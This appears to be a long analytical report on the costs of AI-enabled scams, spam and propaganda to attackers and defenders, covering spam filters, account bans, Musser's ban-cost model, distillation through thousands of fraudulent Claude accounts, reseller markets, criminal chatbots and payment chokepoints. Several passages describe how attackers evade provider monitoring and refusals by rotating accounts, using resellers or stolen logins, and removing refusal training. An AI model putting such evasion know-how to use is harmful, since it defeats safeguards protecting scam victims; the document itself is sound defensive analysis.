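Rewording can get a large share of spam past a filter that depends on text. In the same test, SpamAssassin, a free filter that partly works by learning which words are common in spam, classified up to 73.7% of the reworded spam as legitimate. At most 0.4% got through when a simple program swapped words using a dictionary instead. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, have since published 23,100 AI-written variants of real emails for testing newer detectors. They test each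 detector on the subject and text alone, and with the sender, links and attachments included, so the results can show how much it relies on wording.

Commercial filters gave mixed results in a small test at Teesside University, which used 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. Gmail's low score and its 99.9% block rate could both be right, because most of the 15 billion emails it blocks each day are probably crude bulk mail from senders with bad records. Sixty-three emails are too few to generate complaints or suspicious volumes, so the filter had much less evidence to use. The same applies when a careful attacker sends a few dozen well-written emails.

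Those few dozen emails are more dangerous if each one is tailored to its recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 people at a university. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The click rate was 10.0% for emails that an AI personalised using web searches, at about three cents each, and 24.2% for emails that people personalised. The much smaller experiment by Heiding and colleagues found no such gap between AI and human experts. Czybik's team used fairly basic open-weight models on its own computers, so an attacker with a better model could probably narrow the gap.

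AI text on its own seems to be a manageable problem for large mail providers. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers behind the 51% estimate, said such emails could still be countered effectively as long as they contain only text (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, even though spammers were increasingly using AI (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Google credits its new defences. The drop is encouraging but not conclusive, because fewer reports could also mean that people failed to recognise the better-written scams.

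### When abuse is rare

Email filters have an advantage over other detectors because a large share of the email they examine is spam. On most services, abusers are a small minority, so even a detector that seems excellent can be wrong about most of what it flags.

Suppose a social network has a million users and one in 1,000 is a scammer. Its detector is 99% accurate, meaning it flags 99% of scammers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It catches 990 scammers but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest users, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to scammers. If half of the million users were scammers, the same detector would be right about 99% of the accounts it flagged.

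| Scammers among a million users | Scammers caught | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

If only one user in 1,000 is a scammer, a detector must wrongly flag no more than one honest user in 100,000 for 99% of the accounts it flags to belong to scammers. AI companies face the same problem when they monitor what customers ask their models to do, since nearly all customers are honest.

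When accounts cost almost nothing to open, scammers can open many more of them. If they open 100 times as many, so that there are 100,000 fake accounts and 999,000 honest users, about 91% of the detector's flags will be right, a much higher share than before. But the detector will still flag the same 9,990 honest users, and it will miss 1,000 scam accounts instead of ten.

### A detector that was almost never wrong

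A detector that looks for links between accounts can have very low error rates. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) studied merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts in bulk. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, gives a typical price of $40 per 1,000 accounts in its summary of the study, so they cost about $5,000 in total. During the months they were active, the merchants seem to have registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

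Each merchant registered accounts with software that left patterns. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to find all other accounts that matched the same registration template. About 58 of every million accounts it flagged were not fake, a precision of 99.99%. It found 95% of the millions of accounts it was looking for.

Twitter then suspended the accounts. When the researchers bought more immediately afterwards, 90% were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 50%.

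The merchants didn't change their prices, but buyers got fewer working accounts for their money. At four cents an account, a working one cost 40 cents when 90% didn't work on delivery. Two weeks later it cost eight cents, presumably because merchants had changed their registration software, but that was still twice the list price. Unlike a spam filter, this detector raised *c*, because it destroyed accounts the attacker had already paid for.

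Twitter would have had to keep buying accounts and retraining the classifier to keep the price up. It could afford to, given how little 121,027 accounts cost. AI probably shortens the fortnight that merchants took to adapt, since a coding model can now quickly rewrite a registration script. AI can also speed up the retraining, but the platform must first buy or find enough of the new accounts to train on. Requiring a phone number at registration adds a cost that new software can't remove.

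### The cost of mistakes

Most detectors make more mistakes than Twitter's did, and those mistakes harm innocent users. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened to Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review.

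Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth celebration group in New York, and Meta then banned the accounts for alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

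Meta says its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that all five bans the newspaper asked about came from its older tools. Even if both claims are true, they don't show how many people Meta bans by mistake. If human moderators wrongly banned 100,000 people a year, tools that make 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly ban 87,000. If AI's lower cost led Meta to check twice as many accounts, the total could rise to 174,000.

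Automating appeals is also risky because anyone can use a chatbot to write a polite, detailed appeal, so a scammer can contest every ban with almost no effort. Hackers also target support systems. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

### When the platform earns money from scams

A social network earns money when it sells adverts to scammers, unlike a mail provider, which earns nothing from the spam it delivers. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents from late 2024, in which the company projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers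 who fell below that threshold.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate adverts. He also said users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta didn't publish a corrected estimate, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 10% was.

Some threshold is reasonable, because banning an honest shop does real damage. But a threshold of 95% makes sense only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business. That ratio might be about right if only Meta's interests count, since Meta loses a customer when it bans an honest shop and keeps one when it leaves a fraudster in business. The threshold is much harder to defend once the victims' losses count as well.

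The higher prices raise *c* directly, so they should drive out scammers who barely break even. But the most profitable scammers can still pay, particularly now that AI has cut their other costs, and the platform then earns more from each of them. Regulators could change that incentive by making platforms refund victims or hand over what they earned from fraudulent adverts.

Scams have continued on Meta's services in the meantime. In July 2026, Bell traced fake promotions in the name of the YouTube star MrBeast, which were all over Meta's Twitter rival Threads, to a large network of cryptocurrency scams (*Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam*).

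### What each decision costs the defender

AI has made messages cheaper to judge as well as to write. Gmail's spam-detecting LLM blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day, according to Wen. Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* says that Chrome runs a small model on the user's own computer to spot scam websites. Google therefore doesn't pay for the computing for each check.

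Attackers and platforms use the same kind of model, so the prices of writing and reading messages fall together, but the platform has to read more than the attacker writes. Suppose an attacker pays 0.2 cents to write a message and a platform pays 0.1 cents to have a model read one. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the platform spends a dollar on reading for every 0.2 cents the attacker spends on writing. If both prices fell tenfold, the platform would still pay 500 times as much as the attacker.

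Defenders can limit the cost of filtering by using expensive models sparingly. If a model cost 0.1 cents per email, running it on the 15 billion unwanted emails that Gmail blocks every day would cost $15 million a day, not counting legitimate mail. If checks on the sender's record and known bad links settled 99% of those emails, running the model on the rest would cost $150,000 a day. A provider can also classify a message once and apply the result to every copy. AI-written variants make that harder, so they may do more to raise the cost of filtering than to defeat it.

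Human judgement hasn't become cheaper nearly as fast. On the social network with 1,000 scammers among a million users, half of the 9,990 wrongly flagged people might appeal. If a moderator paid $15 an hour spends five minutes on each appeal, the reviews cost about $6,200, or a little over $6 for each scammer caught. By comparison, a replacement Twitter account cost four cents in 2013. The platform can reduce the cost of reviews by letting AI decide the appeals as well, but Meta's users are petitioning against that practice.

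## Refusals, monitoring and account bans by AI providers

Mail providers and social networks see an attack only when it arrives. A company that sells access to an AI model can act while the attacker is still preparing. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what customers ask for, and ban accounts that break its rules. But a banned customer can open another account or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, so a ban can't set an attacker back more than making that switch would.

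### What a ban costs a propagandist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated that limit for propaganda. A propagandist wants *n* usable social media posts. An AI model drafts them, and a worker reads each draft and either posts it, perhaps after a light edit, or throws it away. The calculation uses these quantities:

- *w* is the worker's hourly wage, which Musser puts at $1.41 to $9.53 from job adverts and press reports about Russian operations.
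- *L* is the number of posts the worker could write in an hour without AI, from 5 to 25.
- *α* is how many times faster the worker can review drafts than write posts, from 2 to 10. Musser took this range from studies of programmers.
- *IC* is the inference cost, the price of running the model to produce one draft, from $0.0006 to $0.024.
- *p*₁ is the share of the monitored model's drafts that are usable, and *p*₂ is the same share for the open-weight model.
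- *λ* is the chance that the provider detects any one draft and bans the account.
- *P* is what each ban costs the propagandist in lost time and a new account. Musser assumes half an hour to two hours of the worker's time, or $6.84 on average.

The worker reviews *αL* drafts an hour, so each draft costs *w*/(*αL*) in wages, plus *IC*. Getting *n* usable posts takes *n*/*p* drafts. On the monitored service, each draft also adds an average of *Pλ* in bans. The two totals are

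monitored model: (*n*/*p*₁) × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*)

open-weight model: (*n*/*p*₂) × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)

The propagandist stays with the monitored model while the first total is smaller. Dividing both by *n*, multiplying by *p*₁ and subtracting the cost of a draft from each side gives

*Pλ* < (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂

The left side is the average cost of bans per draft, and the right side is the cost of a draft multiplied by the monitored model's percentage advantage over the open one. If the two models are equally good, the right side is zero, so even a tiny risk of a ban makes the open model the better choice. Musser uses the same running cost for both models because wages are much larger than that cost.

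If the open model is 90% as good as the monitored one, the monitored one is 1/9 better. Averaged over Musser's ranges, each draft costs about nine cents to review and one cent to generate. The propagandist will therefore tolerate bans that cost up to 1/9 of that ten cents, or about 1.1 cents per draft. At $6.84 per ban, the cost reaches that limit when the detection rate is 0.16%. Musser averaged over 10,000 random combinations of inputs instead of using the average inputs, and got roughly 0.2%, or one draft in 500.

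If 80% of the monitored model's drafts are usable, ten million posts take 12.5 million drafts, and bans add at most about $140,000 to the cost. Musser reports that the maximum added cost is under $250,000 as long as both models produce usable drafts more than half the time. Having people write all ten million posts by hand would cost about $4.4 million, so even perfect monitoring removes only a small part of the savings from using AI.

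The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a much higher maximum, $740,000, for a similar pair of models whose drafts are usable 75% and 70% of the time. That figure looks like an error, since the formula gives about $95,000.

Bans would cost the propagandist far more if no open-weight model existed, because the only alternative would be human writers. On a ten-million-post campaign, the propagandist would accept up to $3.5 million in costs from bans before going back to them. If 75% of a model's drafts were usable, the provider would have to detect about 4% of its drafts to drive the propagandist away, 20 times the rate needed when a good open model is available.

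Making each ban more expensive doesn't raise the maximum the propagandist would pay, which stays at $140,000. If a strict identity check increased *P* tenfold to $68, the propagandist would leave at a detection rate of 0.016% instead of 0.16%. The stricter check is still useful because it lets the provider drive attackers off its service with much weaker detection.

Small campaigns are more likely to stay on the monitored service, because an open model takes some money and effort to set up. In one of Musser's examples, adapting an open model costs $600, both models are equally good, and the provider detects one draft in 1,000. The open model pays off only in campaigns of more than roughly 130,000 usable posts.

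### When AI also does the reviewing

In Musser's model, wages account for about nine of the ten cents that a draft costs. The paper doesn't work out how the cost of bans would change if a second AI model replaced the reviewer, so the following calculation is new. It assumes that writing and checking a draft together cost half a cent, about twice the 2023 price of writing one short post with GPT-4.

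If an open model is 90% as good as the provider's, the propagandist will tolerate only 0.056 cents in ban costs per draft before switching to it. The most that bans can add to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign then falls from $140,000 to about $7,000. If a person has to replace each banned account at a cost of $6.84, one detection in about 12,000 drafts is enough to make the propagandist switch. If software opens the accounts instead, the propagandist can tolerate more bans, but they still add at most about $7,000.

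Without wages, Musser's assumption that both models cost the same to run matters a lot. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the costs of producing and checking one draft with the monitored and the open model. The propagandist stays with the monitored model while

*Pλ* < *m*₂ × *p*₁/*p*₂ − *m*₁

If both models are equally good, the right side is *m*₂ − *m*₁, the difference in running costs. Bans can then cost the attacker no more than the monitored service saves them, which in 2026 is often nothing.

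In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the first price ratio also held for propaganda, the monitored model would have to produce usable drafts about 2.5 times as often to match the open-weight model's cost per usable draft, even with no risk of a ban.

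AISI used the developers' advertised prices, but running a model privately can cost more because the attacker has to find the hardware. Other comparisons show a smaller gap. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model and scores three points lower on a general index.

Some propagandists still prefer the monitored service. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Musser's model accounts only for money, but these users may have valued a familiar product that needs no setup. They may also have thought a ban was unlikely or easy to get around.

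### How far behind open-weight models are

Whether an attacker switches to an open model depends on how much worse that model is at the attacker's task. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months instead, by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models in general ability by roughly three to four months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that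 a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

The gap in hacking ability may be somewhat wider. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, but its tests differ from AISI's, so the two results don't show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

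A lag of a few months hardly matters to a propagandist. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles, only two of which strayed from the required point. Any current open model can write a usable post, so *p*₂ is close to *p*₁ and bans add little cost.

The same lag can be decisive in a long cyberattack. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. If an attack has value only if it reaches the last step, a model that always stalls has a *p*₂ of zero. The attacker then has no open model to switch to and will put up with many bans to keep using the better model.

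### What a refusal costs

Refusals lower *p*₁ because the propagandist can't use a refusal as a draft. If the open model is 90% as good, the monitored model loses its advantage once it refuses about 10% of requests, even if the provider never bans anyone. The actual threshold is a little higher, because a worker can read a refusal faster than a bad draft.

The attacker can instead keep trying to get the monitored model to comply. That takes time and sometimes skill, and the answer may be worse than an unrestricted model's. An extra hour is a long time to spend on one phishing email, but it averages only 0.036 seconds per email for a criminal who can reuse the workaround for 100,000 emails.

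Refusals by open-weight models do even less to stop attackers. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and that attackers can often reverse refusal training once they have the model's parameters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 may still resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

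Many of the requests scammers make also give a model little reason to refuse. Translating "I miss you, did you sleep well?" into Indonesian is harmless unless the user is running a romance scam, and a model can't determine that from one message. Refusing all such requests would block many people who are writing to their partners. To catch the scammer, the provider has to look at everything the account does.

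### The scammers in Poipet

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reported that the company had banned one such group's network of ChatGPT accounts. The group probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have often linked to scam compounds. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate and write messages to victims, create fake dating profiles and forge documents. They ran romance, investment and gambling scams at the same time, and also posed as police officers collecting fines.

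OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. It shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities, and took unspecified steps to keep the scammers from returning. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they had been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify these losses and didn't say how many accounts it had banned or whether the scams continued without ChatGPT.

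OpenAI has repeatedly reported banning Cambodian scammers. *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) covered fake job offers, and *Scam operations* (2025) covered networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. These reports suggest that earlier bans didn't deter other Cambodian scammers from using ChatGPT. They don't show that banned scammers returned, because the groups were probably at least partly different.

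The evidence of displacement is clearer among propagandists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI said it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several AI models. Losing one provider may only inconvenience such groups.

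Defenders of bans reply that monitoring also produces intelligence. In the Poipet case, OpenAI saw job adverts promising flights and visas, records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that mentioned escape attempts. Police looking for trafficking victims could use that information even if the scammers replaced every banned account the next day. WhatsApp and other companies can also use it to find the accounts the scammers use to contact victims. Those accounts are harder to replace than an AI model because the victims already know them.

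A provider loses this intelligence if the scammers move to an open-weight model on their own computers, so making its service unattractive to criminals also means learning less about them. Watching a scam network for a month before banning it may reveal more than banning it on the first day, but people lose money during that month. OpenAI doesn't say in its reports what its partners did with the information, so outsiders can't judge whether waiting would be worth those losses.

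### Twenty thousand accounts at once

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how quickly a well-funded customer can replace banned accounts. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

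According to Anthropic, the companies sent their requests through resellers, who spread them over huge numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

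These figures set an upper bound on *λ*. Even if Anthropic eventually banned all 24,000 accounts, there would be only one ban per 670 exchanges, or 0.15%. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each account handled at least 3,400 on average. At Musser's $6.84 per ban, replacing all 24,000 accounts would cost about $164,000, or one cent per exchange, which a company that trains leading AI models can easily afford.

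A detection rate of 0.15% would have been almost enough to make Musser's propagandist switch to an open model. That was not an alternative for the three companies, because they wanted Claude's answers in particular.

Anthropic found the campaigns mainly by linking accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic says it traced some of them to individual researchers. It has since tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most. Anthropic is describing its competitors, and it used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so its version of events isn't neutral.

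If Anthropic is right, failed bans also make later bans less effective, because the answers a rival collects can help improve the next open-weight model, which then gives banned users a better alternative. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led Raschka's open-weight ranking in December, though nobody has shown how much of its ability came from Claude.

### Resold access and criminal chatbots

A smaller attacker doesn't need to manage thousands of accounts, since resellers also serve individuals. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts of 70% to 90% off the official price. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against account fraud. Some of the access comes from stolen accounts. Okta found thousands of working logins for AI and technology companies in data that infostealers had taken from 5,871 infected computers. One victim received a $25,000 bill for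 AI use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation received one for nearly $1 million.

Other resellers collect free credits. A service called Poison Claude opened accounts to claim $100 welcome credits from Amazon's cloud business, then sold access to Claude models through them. It had nearly 900 active users. Resellers also use free trials and stolen credit cards, according to Willison (2026), which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard.

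Quick bans can reduce resellers' earnings. At 70% to 90% off, $100 of credit sells for $10 to $30. If the provider closes the account after the reseller has used a tenth of the credit, the reseller earns only $1 to $3, which may not cover the cost of registering the account. A ban after the credit has run out costs the reseller nothing.

The reseller's customers barely notice the bans, because the service sends their next request through another account. The cost of a ban, *P*, is therefore close to zero for the attacker, and the reseller recovers its losses through the prices it charges. Stolen accounts also make investigations harder, because the activity traces back to the account's owner.

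Buyers who use unofficial resellers may get a worse model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them closely. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 resold models, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. This suggests some sellers were passing off one model as another, but the test can't prove it. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

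Unreliable access can still be good value. Suppose an answer costs $1 from the official service and 10 cents from a reseller. At those accuracy rates, a correct answer costs $1.19 from the official service and 27 cents from the reseller. An attacker who can identify and discard the wrong answers will buy from the reseller, but one who can't, for example in the middle of a complicated intrusion, is much worse off.

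Criminal chatbots, which sellers advertise as AI without restrictions, have similar problems. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that most are rebranded commercial models or adapted open-weight ones. The best-known brand, WormGPT, closed in August 2023, and unrelated sellers have used the name since. Entry-level subscriptions start at a few dozen dollars, and the most elaborate services cost thousands.

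Rapid7, a security company, describes the market for criminal chatbots as unstable and full of hype. Many of the products disappear quickly or are themselves scams, and at the cheap end criminals mostly use free tools and stolen accounts for ordinary AI services. People still buy criminal chatbots, which suggests that refusals do hinder some users. If every beginner could easily get what they wanted from an ordinary chatbot, fewer of them would pay an unreliable seller for it. But the low price limits how much refusals hinder them, since a few dozen dollars is little to anyone running a profitable scam.

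### A safety case built on effort and response time

Musser's propagandist makes millions of requests, and no single one matters much. Safeguards may do better against one person who needs a long series of answers to cause a disaster. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI company could make one for its safeguards against this kind of misuse. The example covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

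The company first hires people to get past its safeguards and records how long they need to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Whenever a tester would have been banned, the company adds a time penalty instead, because banned testers would spend their time opening accounts rather than looking for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and regain access, and that time determines the penalty.

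The next step is to convert the delay into risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests that an attacker makes per day with an unrestricted model, and *E*(*r*) the extra days that safeguards add to *r* requests. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later:

chance with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

The company then estimates how long attackers are willing to keep trying. It calculates the yearly risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the average chance of success given how long people persist, and the damage from each success. It subtracts the risk that would exist without its model to find the risk the model adds.

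Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people a year make an attempt. With an unrestricted model, those who persist for 30 days have a 20% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner fails. If 50 people last 30 days, ten succeed. If safeguards add 60 days and only ten people last the full 90, two succeed at the same success rate. If one person would have succeeded without the model, the safeguards have cut the model's added risk from nine successes a year to one.

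Safeguards can also fail suddenly, for example if someone publishes a method that defeats them all. Clymer and colleagues assume that the company can fix the problem or restrict access within a month. That was fast enough in their simulation, where risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. However, the three-month figure depends on made-up inputs.

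The argument is weakest when harm is quick or takes only a few requests, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a provider has a 0.2% chance of detecting each harmful request. An attacker who needs 1,000 requests has a 13.5% chance of making all of them undetected, while one who needs only 20 has a 96% chance and may finish before anyone can respond.

The penalty for bans is also hard to estimate. The testers can't legally buy stolen accounts, so experts have to guess how much time buying them would save. Given the market Kirk describes, it could save nearly all of the time added by the penalty. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers give up because the work takes too long. If an AI agent does most of the work, 60 extra days may require little effort from its owner, and many more people might continue for the full 90.

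Another problem for this kind of safety case is that better open-weight models increase the risk that exists without the company's model. The company subtracts that risk from the total, so its own added risk shrinks. It could therefore pass its own test more easily while the world becomes more dangerous. The subtraction correctly shows what one company can change, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

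### Restricted release

Besides banning accounts, a company can offer its strongest model only to selected customers, such as the companies that maintain widely used software. In Musser's terms, an attacker without access to that model has only *p*₂ from the start, so the restriction is as valuable as the restricted model's advantage over the best alternative.

That gap is most valuable for cyberattacks in which one success is enough. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have equally capable ones. In an invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 20% of the remaining ones each month, leaving 640 after two months and about 330 after five. Those three extra months of delay would prevent nearly half of the attacks that could otherwise use the flaws. If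 defenders don't use the time, the same attacks happen later.

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Carlini and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the model tested could find flaws but couldn't produce working attacks. Defenders who find flaws first therefore also need to deliver fixes quickly, or their head start may help attackers.

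Published estimates of the lag probably understate the head start that restricted release can provide. Raschka compares open models only with publicly available closed models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company restricts a model for three months before selling it to everyone, and open developers match it four months after that, defenders get seven months. Restriction may also slow open developers by preventing them from collecting the model's answers.

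Restricted access makes monitoring easier too. With a million customers, even a good detector mostly flags honest people, but a company with 200 carefully chosen customers can have staff look into anything unusual. An attacker would have to steal one of those customers' accounts, which the company could make harder by limiting each account to known computers. However, a single stolen account could be enough for a very damaging attack.

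Restricting a model to chosen customers also keeps it from many honest defenders. A small hospital may need more help than a large software company but is less likely to be chosen. Extending the restriction gives the chosen defenders more time but makes everyone else wait longer.

A single developer can also end the head start by publishing an equally capable open-weight model. AISI points out that nobody can withdraw such a model after its release. The White House has a voluntary process for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it didn't cover open ones at the time, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

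Supporters of open models argue that the models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is more convincing for a technology company with its own security staff than for a hospital.

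## Payments and cashing out

An attacker with an unrestricted AI model still has to get paid. The money normally passes through a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency company that could refuse to handle it. This helps defenders more when few of these companies will deal with criminals and when an attacker needs a long time to find a new one.

### From a spam link to a bank in Baku

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the email to the bank that collected the customer's money. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion links from companies that collect spam and from infected computers that the researchers ran themselves. Their software looked up each domain's registrar and host, then opened the pages in ordinary browsers and grouped those with similar code. They ended up with 45 sales organisations, which offered drugs,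 fake luxury goods and pirated software through 69,002 domains. These organisations run the shops and pay spammers a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale.

The researchers also tried to place 120 orders. Banks authorised 76 of them, 56 ended in payment, and 49 products arrived. The company that issued the researchers' payment cards showed them which bank had collected the money for each shop. The 76 authorised orders went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

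That percentage measures the amount of spam advertising each shop, not its sales. It is also based on the assumption that all of an organisation's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases almost always confirmed. The other stages were less concentrated, and their suppliers were much easier to replace.

| Input | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives in 2010–11 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
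| Domain name | almost 40% | about 900 accredited registrars | minutes, under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | just over 10% | thousands of companies, millions of hijacked computers | on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Merchant account | over 60% | the few banks willing to take the risk | at least five days, often weeks |

A merchant account is an arrangement with a bank that lets a shop take card payments. Opening one involves the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor, each of which may check the applicant. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find anyone who would provide an account in less than five days, even among middlemen who advertised ready-made shell companies. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found that many sellers had changed banks, but they saw only one bank they hadn't seen before.

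AI can fill in application forms and invent a plausible business, so it probably helps sellers apply to more banks at once. It doesn't speed up a bank's approval or increase the number of banks that want such customers.

The team suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the few banks involved. The issuers could update such a blacklist faster than a seller could open a new account, which is unusual because attackers normally move faster.

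### What happened when brand owners complained

Brand owners tried something similar from late 2011. An investigator bought a counterfeit product, the card network identified the shop's bank, and the bank had to deal with the account or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sellers of drugs and pirated software for two years, using 676 attempted orders and records of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

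The researchers then looked at what the seller did after an account went out of use. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Drug sellers who were the subject of a complaint mostly found another bank, and were no more likely to stop taking payments than sellers whose accounts had closed for some other reason. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, although that is based on six cases out of 16. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because the manufacturer complained about every seller and pursued each new account as soon as it appeared. One participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "The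 sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's term for pirated software.

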